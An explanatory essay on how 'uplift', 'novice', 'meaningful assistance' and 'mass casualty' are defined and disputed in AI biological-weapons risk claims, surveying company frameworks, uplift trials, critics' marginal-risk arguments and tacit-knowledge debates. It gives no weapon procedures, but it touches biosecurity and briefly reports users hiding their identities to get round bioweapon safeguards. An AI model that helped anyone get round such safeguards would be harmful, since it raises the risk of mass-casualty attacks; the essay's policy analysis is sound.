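# What "uplift", "novice", "meaningful assistance" and "mass casualty" mean in claims about AI and biological weapons

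## The four terms and the documents that use them

Since 2023, AI developers, governments and researchers have argued about whether AI systems could help people make biological weapons. Developers test their models for this danger and publish the results, legislators have passed laws that touch on it, and campaigners cite both the results and the laws. A typical claim is that AI gives novices meaningful uplift toward a mass-casualty weapon. "Uplift" is how much better someone does at a task with an AI system than under a stated comparison condition, called the baseline. A "novice" is someone without expertise in the relevant biology. Help is "meaningful" if it is large enough to matter, and a "mass-casualty" weapon is one that harms many people.

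The sentence doesn't specify what the AI is compared with, whom it helps, how much it helps, or how much harm could result. One reader may take it to mean that a biology student finds answers somewhat faster with a chatbot than with a search engine while working toward a weapon that could injure a few dozen people. Another may take it to mean that someone who has never worked in a laboratory now has a fair chance of killing thousands. The wording fits both readings, but evidence for the first would be barely relevant to the second.

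Even "AI" is used loosely in these claims. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim said in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." Chatbots explain things in ordinary language, but biological design tools, specialised models that, for instance, predict a protein's shape, give output that means little to an outsider. The article's writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in one of these tools and understood almost none of the result.

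### Who writes what

Much of the wording comes from frontier safety frameworks, which are policies developers publish saying which dangerous capabilities they will test for and which safeguards they will add if they find them. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it described as voluntary in a February post (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a *Preparedness Framework*. Each company writes its own framework, applies it to its own models and can rewrite it. In the first version of OpenAI's framework (OpenAI, 2023), a Safety Advisory Group weighed the evidence, and the company's leadership made decisions that the board could overrule.

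The main part of a framework is its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer says it will need stronger safeguards. The first version of OpenAI's framework had four levels for each kind of risk, from low to critical. The definitions use phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", so someone at the company has to turn them into tests with a pass mark.

The results go into a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on a test of knowledge about biological risk and refused 9.4%. Because safety training may hide knowledge that the model has, OpenAI also computed a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer,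 which was 85.0%. The company's indicative threshold for its High level is 80%, so whether the model passed it on this test depended on how refusals were counted. With that adjustment, the model passed the threshold on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the High rating. The company noted in the card that such tests measure particular abilities and don't fully assess the capacity to cause biological harm.

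In an uplift trial, researchers at a company, a government institute or a university recruit participants, give some of them an AI system and the rest something else (usually the internet), set everyone the same task and compare the results. In an invented example, 10 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone and 15 in 100 succeed with both the internet and the AI system. Uplift can then be accurately described as five percentage points or as a 50% increase. The result holds for those participants, that task and that comparison. It has no automatic consequences, so a developer or a regulator has to decide what weight to give it.

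Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The vocabulary did not keep one meaning as it moved from company policy into law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions, such as the one in SB 53, to separate compliance documents. OpenAI also has a separate document for its regulatory obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The meaning of "catastrophic risk" in a company's statement can therefore depend on which document the statement comes from.

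### What follows when a developer declares a threshold reached

In 2023, Anthropic's and OpenAI's written policies required them to stop developing or releasing a model until they had adequate protections. Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the matching safety requirements. OpenAI scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. If a model scored high before safeguards, the company had to harden its security and could release the model only once safeguards had reduced the risk to medium. If a model scored critical, the company could not develop it further until safeguards had reduced the risk to high.

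Anthropic has since loosened the link. A table in its 2026 policy lists each threshold, what the company plans to do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay in some narrower situations, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate much of AI research. The more basic of its two biology thresholds concerns help with known kinds of weapon. The plan for that threshold consists of safeguards Anthropic already maintains: classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for vetted users, payments to outsiders who find ways round the classifiers, and security against theft of the model.

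A declaration now mostly changes who can use a model and what it will answer. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High for biological and chemical risk and restricted it to approved organisations, although Infobae notes that it runs on the same underlying parameters as the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity and tied this to stronger safeguards.

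Ordinary users experience these decisions as refusals. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks on the model by about 85% in August 2026 because the filters were catching harmless questions, but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A safeguard a company has announced may also not be running everywhere. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in a Risk Report, a type of document it introduced in 2026. A Risk Report covers all the company's public models every three to six months and assesses the overall danger, whereas a system card accompanies one release.

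### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing comparisons

Critics call the four terms "vague", but that one complaint covers three different faults, and each needs a different repair.

A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. "Casualty" is ambiguous because some writers count only the dead and others count the dead and the injured. A reader can find out which meaning is intended by asking the writer.

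Developers do correct such faults in their own texts. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress could refer to progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. The two differ because doubling productivity need not double progress. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant progress in capabilities and changed the wording. That threshold concerns AI research, not biology, but the correction was typical in that the company had one meaning in mind and only had to state it.

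"Novice" and "meaningful" are vague in the way "tall" is. "Tall" has a single meaning but no sharp boundary. A man of 150 centimetres is not tall and a man of 200 is, but no particular centimetre separates the two groups, and looking it up or asking the speaker will not produce one. The only remedy is to draw a line, as legislators do when they set the voting age at eighteen, and to accept that it will look arbitrary for cases near it. A second-year biology student, a nurse and a chemistry teacher each know something relevant, and a definition of "novice" has to put each of them on one side or the other.

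The third fault is to claim "uplift" without a baseline, which leaves the claim incomplete even if every word in it is clear. An advertisement has the same fault if it says that a detergent cleans 30% better but not whether the comparison is with water, a rival brand or last year's formula. The baseline can be left out even when people are careful. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected a score in the system card for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, had run the evaluation. The original score came from a run with web search switched on, while the models it was compared with had worked without search. The difference is small, but the first score combined the effect of a newer model with the effect of web search, and readers of the card could not have separated them.

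A phrase can be unclear in more than one way. In "mass casualty", "casualty" is ambiguous and "mass" is vague, so a writer who specifies "deaths" still hasn't said how many. In "meaningful uplift for novices", "meaningful" and "novices" are both vague, and the phrase leaves out what the uplift is compared with.

### Wet lab and in silico

A further distinction is between help with "in silico" work and help with "wet lab" work. Biologists use "in silico" for work on a computer, and here the term also covers work on paper, such as answering questions or writing a plan. "Wet lab" work is physical work with living or chemical material. Tests on paper are cheaper, faster and far safer to run, so much of the evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from them.

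A good written plan is still a long way from a weapon. Turning one into the other takes materials and equipment, trial and error, and what scholars call tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing and cannot easily put into words. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that instructions from a chatbot with disabled safeguards are unlikely to be enough to create a usable weapon, and that the step into the physical world is a major bottleneck. She cites a March 2025 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, whose panel thought AI was most useful in design and found that biological AI tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into a physical product.

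That finding is about the design tools of early 2025 and should not be extended to a chatbot that coaches a person through each failure. Sundaram notes that more interactive teaching, together with laboratory automation, might lower the barrier of tacit knowledge. Results on paper and results in the laboratory can therefore differ in either direction as models change, and anyone making a claim about uplift has to state which kind of result it rests on.

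An attacker who produces a pathogen must still carry out the attack, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side less well than production. Transformer also points out that the United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people a year to PhD level in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks remain extremely rare. This is good evidence that skill alone seldom leads to violence, but weaker evidence about novices, because the worry there is about people who already have the motive and lack the skill.

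### How the vocabulary formed

Three documents from the last months of 2023 set much of the pattern, though they used different terms for the person helped and the amount of help. Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 19 September, introduced AI Safety Levels, a set of graded precautions modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It used search engines and textbooks as the baseline for added risk. On 30 October President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which instructed federal agencies on AI. Its definition of risky general-purpose models, discussed in a commentary by the think tank CNAS (2023), included models capable of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons including chemical and biological ones. On 18 December OpenAI set out levels that depended on whether the help went to existing experts,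 people with basic training in a relevant field, or anyone at all.

President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The companies kept their documents but revised them. In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term "AI Safety Level" to sets of safeguards; the term had previously covered models as well. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially "uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, a use of the word that does not refer to novices. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, is organised around "severe harm".

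Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 14 May, still contained the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Later that month the company released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards as a precaution, and in July OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent. Each company said that it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability, but neither said that its model had reached it. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons in May. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework too. In October it was still using the existing levels to rate GPT-Rosalind-6.

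## The argument that loose terms inflate the threat

Some researchers, some officials, and advocates of openly released models think these terms make the danger look larger than the evidence warrants. Their main objection is that when a model does well on a developer's test of biology questions, people repeat the score as if it measured the ability to make a weapon.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines how eight AI companies test their models for biological risk, and some of its findings support the critics. Ho and Berg knew of no public information on whether four of the eight ran any such tests. One common test gives a model a published laboratory protocol with an artificial error and asks it to find the error. Ho and Berg doubt that this measures much, since a real attacker could look up the correct version. They thought another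 test often read like a science quiz. They argue that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is ambiguous. By June 2025, leading models were scoring close to the maximum on most of these tests.

The critics also object to claims of "uplift" that name no baseline. An encyclopaedia or any chatbot gives uplift compared with having no source of information at all. No trial result could contradict a claim that does not specify the comparison, because some comparison will always make it true. The critics consider such a claim a poor basis for a law.

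### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this complaint into a method. They were writing about open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's knowledge. They saw that researchers could start from the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. Open models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, which sounds alarming, but the same information is on the public internet, which sounds reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues proposed to settle such disputes by estimating marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Their method has six steps:

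1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. A lone individual and a government need separate analyses.
2. Work out how much risk there is without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal. In biology, these include the checks that some sellers of synthetic DNA run on orders.
4. Give evidence of what the model adds, given that risk and those defences. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia only duplicates a risk that was already there.
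5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven published analyses, each about a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. The analysis of biological weapons, by Gopal and colleagues, described the threat and at least partly covered existing defences. It did not cover the existing risk, the evidence of marginal risk, how easy new defences would be or its own uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete analysis may contain no errors, but can't show by itself that open models have made society less safe.

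The method can also give worrying results. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open models let people with no special skill produce images of a specific person. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws. Anyone who uses the method to dismiss fears about biological weapons therefore has to change their mind if good evidence of added risk appears.

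Kapoor and colleagues' method also lets the analyst choose the baseline, such as web search or a closed model that the developer keeps on its own servers. An open model might add a lot of risk compared with web search and almost none compared with a closed model whose filters are easy to get round. They concede that the method covers only known risks and offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

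*Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a blunter version of the argument. The chief obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. If a similar obstacle makes up 99.9% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, and lack of knowledge only 0.1%, then the language models the essay considers can remove only that 0.1%.

 

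That arithmetic adds the difficulties together, but when every step has to succeed, the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the knowledge right without a model, a 9 in 10 chance with one, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing everything else. The model raises the overall chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. The attempt would almost certainly fail either way, as the essay says. Whether the ninefold increase matters depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would do.

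### What Peppin and colleagues reviewed

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that the evidence doesn't justify the alarm. It was first posted in December 2024, and the final version was published in June 2025. Kapoor and Bommasani were among its thirteen authors, so the two papers aren't independent. It reviews published research on two threat models, or accounts of how AI could lead to harm. In one, a chatbot helps someone gather information and plan an attack. In the other, a biological design tool helps someone identify a new toxin or make a pathogen more dangerous.

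The critics compared four studies of chatbots. In the earliest, from 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues had three groups of three or four students with no scientific training use chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The team concluded that once scientists credibly identify a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, language models will make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience. This study is the critics' best example because it drew a conclusion about access to a pathogen from students who had only gathered information, and because no group had tried the exercise with the internet alone.

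RAND and OpenAI added the missing comparison in 2024, and neither found statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without publishing the number of participants. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies.

Peppin and colleagues thought both the data and the accounts of harm were thin. Information matters early in the long chain from malicious intent to the release of a live organism, and they knew of no empirical study linking a chatbot's help with information to any later stage. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

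They found the case about design tools weak for different reasons. Predicted protein structures are less useful for drug design than experimentally measured ones, and the biological data needed to train better tools is expensive and often proprietary. The tools also take expertise to use, which they thought largely limits the risk to governments and sophisticated users. They knew of no one who had caused real harm by misusing these tools.

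They asked researchers to study the whole chain instead of testing only what models know about biology. They wanted more focus on models built or trained for biological work than on general-purpose models as a whole. They also asked for more precise threat models and better-controlled trials, and warned policymakers against relying on or requiring tests of doubtful validity. They considered increased biological risk from AI a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but said it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility.

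Their own wording has some of the faults they criticise. They conclude that current chatbots do not "meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack, but they define "meaningfully" no better than the companies do. According to the caption of their table of studies, every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. A non-significant result from a small trial is also weak evidence of no effect, since such a trial can easily miss a moderate one.

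### The charge of self-interest

Other critics look at who gains from the warnings. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture is when an industry or a company shapes rules for its own benefit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rebutted the accusation within a week, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. In August 2026 Sacks was still arguing that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open models, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

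Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and defender of open models, made a similar complaint after Anthropic reported an AI-driven cyberattack in November 2025. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

The charge has some basis. As Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out, companies that keep their models closed stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. But Sacks was complaining about state regulation and LeCun about a report on hacking, so their remarks are at most indirect evidence about biological claims.

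Companies also have reasons to play down danger. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, notes that a developer that delays a release for more careful testing may lose ground to a less careful rival. Ho and Berg write that a company that reports less biological risk faces fewer demands for safeguards.

In June 2026, executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic joined calls for Congress to make screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders mandatory, according to SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*. This campaign is hard to explain as an attack on competitors, because the rule would burden companies that sell genetic material and do nothing to keep rival AI developers out of the market. A cynic could answer that it would also make another industry pay for safety.

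The critics have interests too. Peppin worked at Cohere and one of his co-authors at Mistral, both AI developers, and Kapoor's co-authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which both had a stake in open models. These ties don't show that anyone's argument is wrong. Motive matters most where outsiders can't check the evidence, and Ho and Berg found that they often had to take the companies' biological test results on trust. Clearer definitions and published methods would make motive less important.

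### Vague claims can be true

If a company claims "meaningful uplift for novices" without defining the terms, nobody can design a trial to refute it, and the company shouldn't get credit for a scientific finding. But models may still help novices, just as tomorrow may be windy even if a forecast of "quite windy" is hard to score. The critics sometimes move from "the evidence does not show this" to "this is not happening", but only the first follows from the faults they identify.

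Stating a baseline does not always make a claim testable. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic compared participants' scores with an internet-only baseline of 25% and treated a fivefold increase as a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg point out that five times 25% is 125%, and that Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, no result could have reached the threshold. In that case, the imprecision would have made the model look safer than it was.

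Some warnings are also unclear about which models they cover. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* complained that open-source advocates keep rebutting the claim that current models are dangerous enough, when the worry is about later ones. The complaint is fair to careful writers, and Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusions to current models. But the conclusion of Soice and colleagues, though it depends on scientists first identifying a suitable pathogen, refers to language models in general, so a sceptic can read it as a claim about the chatbots of 2023 while a worried reader takes it as a forecast about their successors.

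### Which premises newer evidence has overtaken

Newer evidence has weakened the premise that chatbots only repeat what is already online. In January 2024 a US commission on biotechnology concluded that "at this time" language models provided no new information beyond the internet, and Peppin and colleagues cited this in support of their view. SecureBio has since published a test of practical virology problems whose answers are meant to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and Ho and Berg reported in June 2025 that models had exceeded the expert baseline. The results show that web search is no longer a good stand-in for what a model knows, though not that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio also told Transformer that getting a synthesised answer to a typed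 question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

Researchers have also begun to test laboratory work, so studies are no longer limited to access to information. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a December 2025 study by Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues that measured uplift in a real biological laboratory. A wet-lab trial with novices followed in 2026. A laboratory study can't show whether an attacker could equip a laboratory unnoticed or carry out a release, so the request for analysis of the whole chain still applies.

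Companies' own reassurances have also changed. In their 2024 preprint, Peppin and colleagues quoted OpenAI's statement that its o1 models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats" because they cannot replace hands-on skills. In the final version, six months later, they dropped that passage and discussed newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic said was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology tests. They kept their overall conclusion.

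Of the argument's premises, the absence of confirmed harm has held up best, though there is now evidence of suspicious use. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report included five biological cases, three of them involving viruses. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson (2026) stresses that the users in all five tried to hide their identities and get round the safeguards. He also quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who said it was impossible to determine whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme.

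Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, made the marginal-risk argument in response to the report. He had seen no case in it that "couldn't have been achieved without AI". But he added that AI makes the protocols accessible to more people and so increases the risk of misuse. Both remarks can be true, because an expert may gain little from a model that helps a less skilled person a good deal.

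## The argument that loose terms hide the threat

A developer that wants to reassure the public has to show what its model does for beginners as well as for experts, and some critics think that loose terms make this too easy. The developer that judges its own model also has to pay for extra safeguards or a delayed release if the model crosses the threshold. If the threshold depends on whether help is "meaningful", and the developer has never said how much help that is, it can call almost any test result "not meaningful". Staff may sincerely read an unclear result in the way that lets the release go ahead, and an outsider who disagrees has no figure to cite against them.

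A denial of "meaningful uplift" is therefore as hard to test as an assertion of it.

### OpenAI's rating of o1-preview

The best-documented example dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1-preview model. Under the first version of the company's framework, a model was Medium risk if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to existing experts trying to create a known threat. It was High risk if such assistance enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create one. Only a High rating would have held up the release, so the decision depended heavily on whether the help for beginners was "meaningful", which the framework did not quantify.

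In the system card, OpenAI (2024) rated the model Medium, up from Low for the earlier GPT-4o. The evidence about experts was fairly strong. Six biologists used o1-preview for a week to answer questions about biological threats, and all six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet gave them. In another exercise, 44 biology experts compared models' answers with those of human experts. They preferred the answers from a version of o1-preview without the final safety training 72% of the time for accuracy. They judged its answers easier to carry out in a laboratory 74% of the time, although they did not try them.

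The card's case about beginners was the one that Peppin and colleagues quoted in their preprint: the models could not replace hands-on laboratory skills.

Luca Righetti examined that claim in October 2024 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI was developing a hands-on test with Los Alamos National Laboratory. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers there had been assessing GPT-4o's help with standard laboratory tasks since July. OpenAI released o1-preview before the test was finished and shared no preliminary results. The card relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti reasoned that these would support OpenAI's claim only if they were clearly easier than coaching a novice and the model clearly failed them.

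The first, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can find the error in a laboratory protocol, the kind of test that Ho and Berg later criticised. A near-final version of o1-preview scored 74.5% and the final model 81%. The test's creators had found that human experts with Google scored about 79%, so the model did about as well as the experts, but the system card left out the expert score.

Gryphon Scientific wrote the second test, on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The near-final o1-preview scored 69.1% and GPT-4o 66.7%. OpenAI published no score for human experts, so nobody outside the company could tell whether 69.1% was a failure. Righetti pointed out that well-known tests of this type contain many questions with disputed answers, and that 69% might already match an expert's score.

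Only the third test showed a clear gap between o1-preview and experts. It consists of puzzles about multi-step work with DNA, and o1-preview scored 39.4%, about halfway between guessing (20%) and experts (60%). But the test's creators meant it to measure help for professional researchers, and its puzzles may be harder than some of the work a weapon would require. The experts also had specialised software and up to an hour per question. Righetti thought that a novice working through the problems step by step with the model might do better than the model alone. The US AI Safety Institute had given o1-preview specialised software in a pilot study and found no clear effect on its score, which is some evidence against his argument.

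Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and that he did not know whether OpenAI could either. He credited OpenAI with publishing enough for an outsider to check its reasoning, which other companies had not done.

The tests were partly to blame, but so was the wording. Because the framework said only "meaningfully", multiple-choice scores seemed to show whether a model was High. If the framework had instead defined a High model as one with which beginners complete a stated laboratory task twice as often as without it, those scores would clearly not have been enough, and OpenAI would have had to wait for the laboratory results or admit that it was guessing.

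### How the rating has changed since

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* gave the model the same Medium rating for these weapons in January 2025. In April the company's new framework dropped the Low and Medium levels, leaving only High and Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI first used the High rating in July, for ChatGPT agent, and still rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High in October 2026.

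The o1-preview dispute therefore no longer matters for safeguards. The later ratings don't show that the 2024 rating was wrong, since the later models were more capable and the first High rating was a precaution. But the point about hands-on skills kept OpenAI's models below High for only about ten months.

When o1-preview moved from Low to Medium, the public learned that a model had begun to help experts, and OpenAI wrote that this ability might be a leading indicator of what was to come. One drawback of abolishing the lower levels is that the current framework has no level for recording such a step.

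### What share of novices?

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is rated High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could have done with the tools available in 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by a website that follows AI companies' safety policies, called the new framework clearly better than the old one but objected that the definition leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100%.

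The two readings imply very different risks. If a thousand novices each make a serious attempt and the model enables 0.01% of them, there is about a one-in-ten chance that anyone succeeds. If it enables 100%, all thousand succeed. The readings also call for different evidence. At the lower rate, a trial with 100 participants would have only about a 1% chance of seeing any success, so a company that adopted the low reading could not rule out danger with any trial it could afford. A company that adopted the high reading could declare almost any model safe, since some participants will always fail.

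The framework is equally vague about the remedy. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and AI Lab Watch objected that this wording could fit any level of danger. AI Lab Watch also pointed out that OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. But a company needs an upper bound to say that a model is below a threshold. AI Lab Watch suggested adding a safety margin to the scores, and the framework does not mention one. Anthropic had done something similar with Claude 3 when, as Righetti noted, it estimated a 30% chance that the model would reach one of its warning levels within three months.

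When a definition needs this much interpretation, it matters who interprets it. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised audits by qualified, independent third parties. AI Lab Watch, a harsh critic that calls the company very untrustworthy on safety, says OpenAI ignored the promise. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. Outsiders such as SecureBio test the company's models but don't set the rating. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, the company's own Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

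The staff who apply the definition can also change. OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August 2026 and divided oversight of biological and other extreme risks among other departments, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site. A numerical threshold would survive such a reorganisation, but one team's understanding of "meaningful" may not.

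The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that researchers and governments keep key evidence about biological weapons confidential to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to withhold test questions and dangerous answers, but a weak reason to withhold the pass mark or the score that human experts achieved.

### Does tacit knowledge give false comfort?

OpenAI's reassurance in 2024 relied on the view that laboratory skill cannot be learned from text. Brent and McKelvey dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which the US research organisation RAND published on 31 December 2025. The paper argues that safety assessments give a false sense of security because they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier and use benchmarks that don't resemble what a motivated person would have to do.

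Brent and McKelvey start from the view that knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words, as Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia explains in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). They then break the supposed barrier into separate abilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a language model could give useful guidance on each.

Brent and McKelvey's historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for his 2011 attack. Breivik had no real scientific training. He learned from material on the internet, solved problems as they arose and kept notes, partly as a record and partly as a manual for others. Brent and McKelvey assert that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory procedures used with animal viruses.

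They also questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory task that produces a live virus, and concluded that all three gave accurate guidance. One was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low. An earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), called for better benchmarks but conceded that it might already be too late for them to help.

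The evidence is too weak to establish the conclusion. Brent and McKelvey judged the models' text but had no beginner follow it in a laboratory. Breivik's case shows that an untrained person can sometimes master difficult technical work, so a company should not assume that untrained people will fail. But he did it in 2011 without a chatbot, so his case can't show how much a chatbot adds. A single success also shows only that the share of novices who can manage such work is above zero, and that share could still be 0.01%.

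Biology may also be harder to teach oneself than explosives. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay that draws on conversations with scientists and biosecurity experts, Olvera explains that a trace of contamination usually makes no difference in chemistry, but a stray organism in a biological culture multiplies and can ruin it. She describes laboratory work as an apprenticeship in which students may need fifty attempts to learn to handle liquids correctly. Her counterexample to Breivik is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had both an estimated $1 billion and trained specialists but harmed no one when it sprayed what its members believed was anthrax from a rooftop.

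One reader who had worked with DNA called her essay a slight exaggeration. The reader said basic coordination and first-year chemistry are enough for most of the tasks it describes, and thought Aum's incompetence was too unusual to generalise from.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, criticises analysts who define tacit knowledge as tips that an expert could write down, though she doesn't name Brent and McKelvey. She argues that some skills are unconscious even in the people who have them, and that others belong to a team and disappear when it breaks up. When a Soviet institute sent its anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, the factory received extensive protocols and samples but could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work alongside its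 staff. It took five years to achieve production. She adds that novices can't tell when a model's advice is wrong.

She has good evidence against the idea that instructions are enough, but it comes from a state programme producing at industrial scale, and a lone attacker might settle for much less. The Belfer Center at Harvard is closer to Brent and McKelvey's view. It holds that language models can substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience.

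Part of this disagreement is over what "tacit knowledge" means. If it means whatever nobody has yet written down, a model trained on a great deal of text may supply some of it, but if it means what people can learn only through practice, no text can. Under either definition, only a trial that puts beginners in a laboratory, like the one that followed in 2026, can test whether they can do the work with a chatbot's help.

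### The threshold above

Whether models "meaningfully" help novices now has less effect on what companies do, because OpenAI and Anthropic already apply safeguards meant for that danger. The dispute has moved to the next threshold, which developers say their models have not crossed. In OpenAI's framework this is Critical, which in biology covers models that help experts create dangerous new threats or that can do the laboratory work without people. OpenAI had placed no model at that level in any field until it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Anthropic's counterpart is its threshold for novel biological weapons, which it reworded in May.

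OpenAI's tests have moved the same way. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner 2026) describes three from November. In the first, the model must predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the second, it must invent new methods in computational biology, which are graded separately for novelty and accuracy. In the third, designed by Sequitur Research, it tries to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms.

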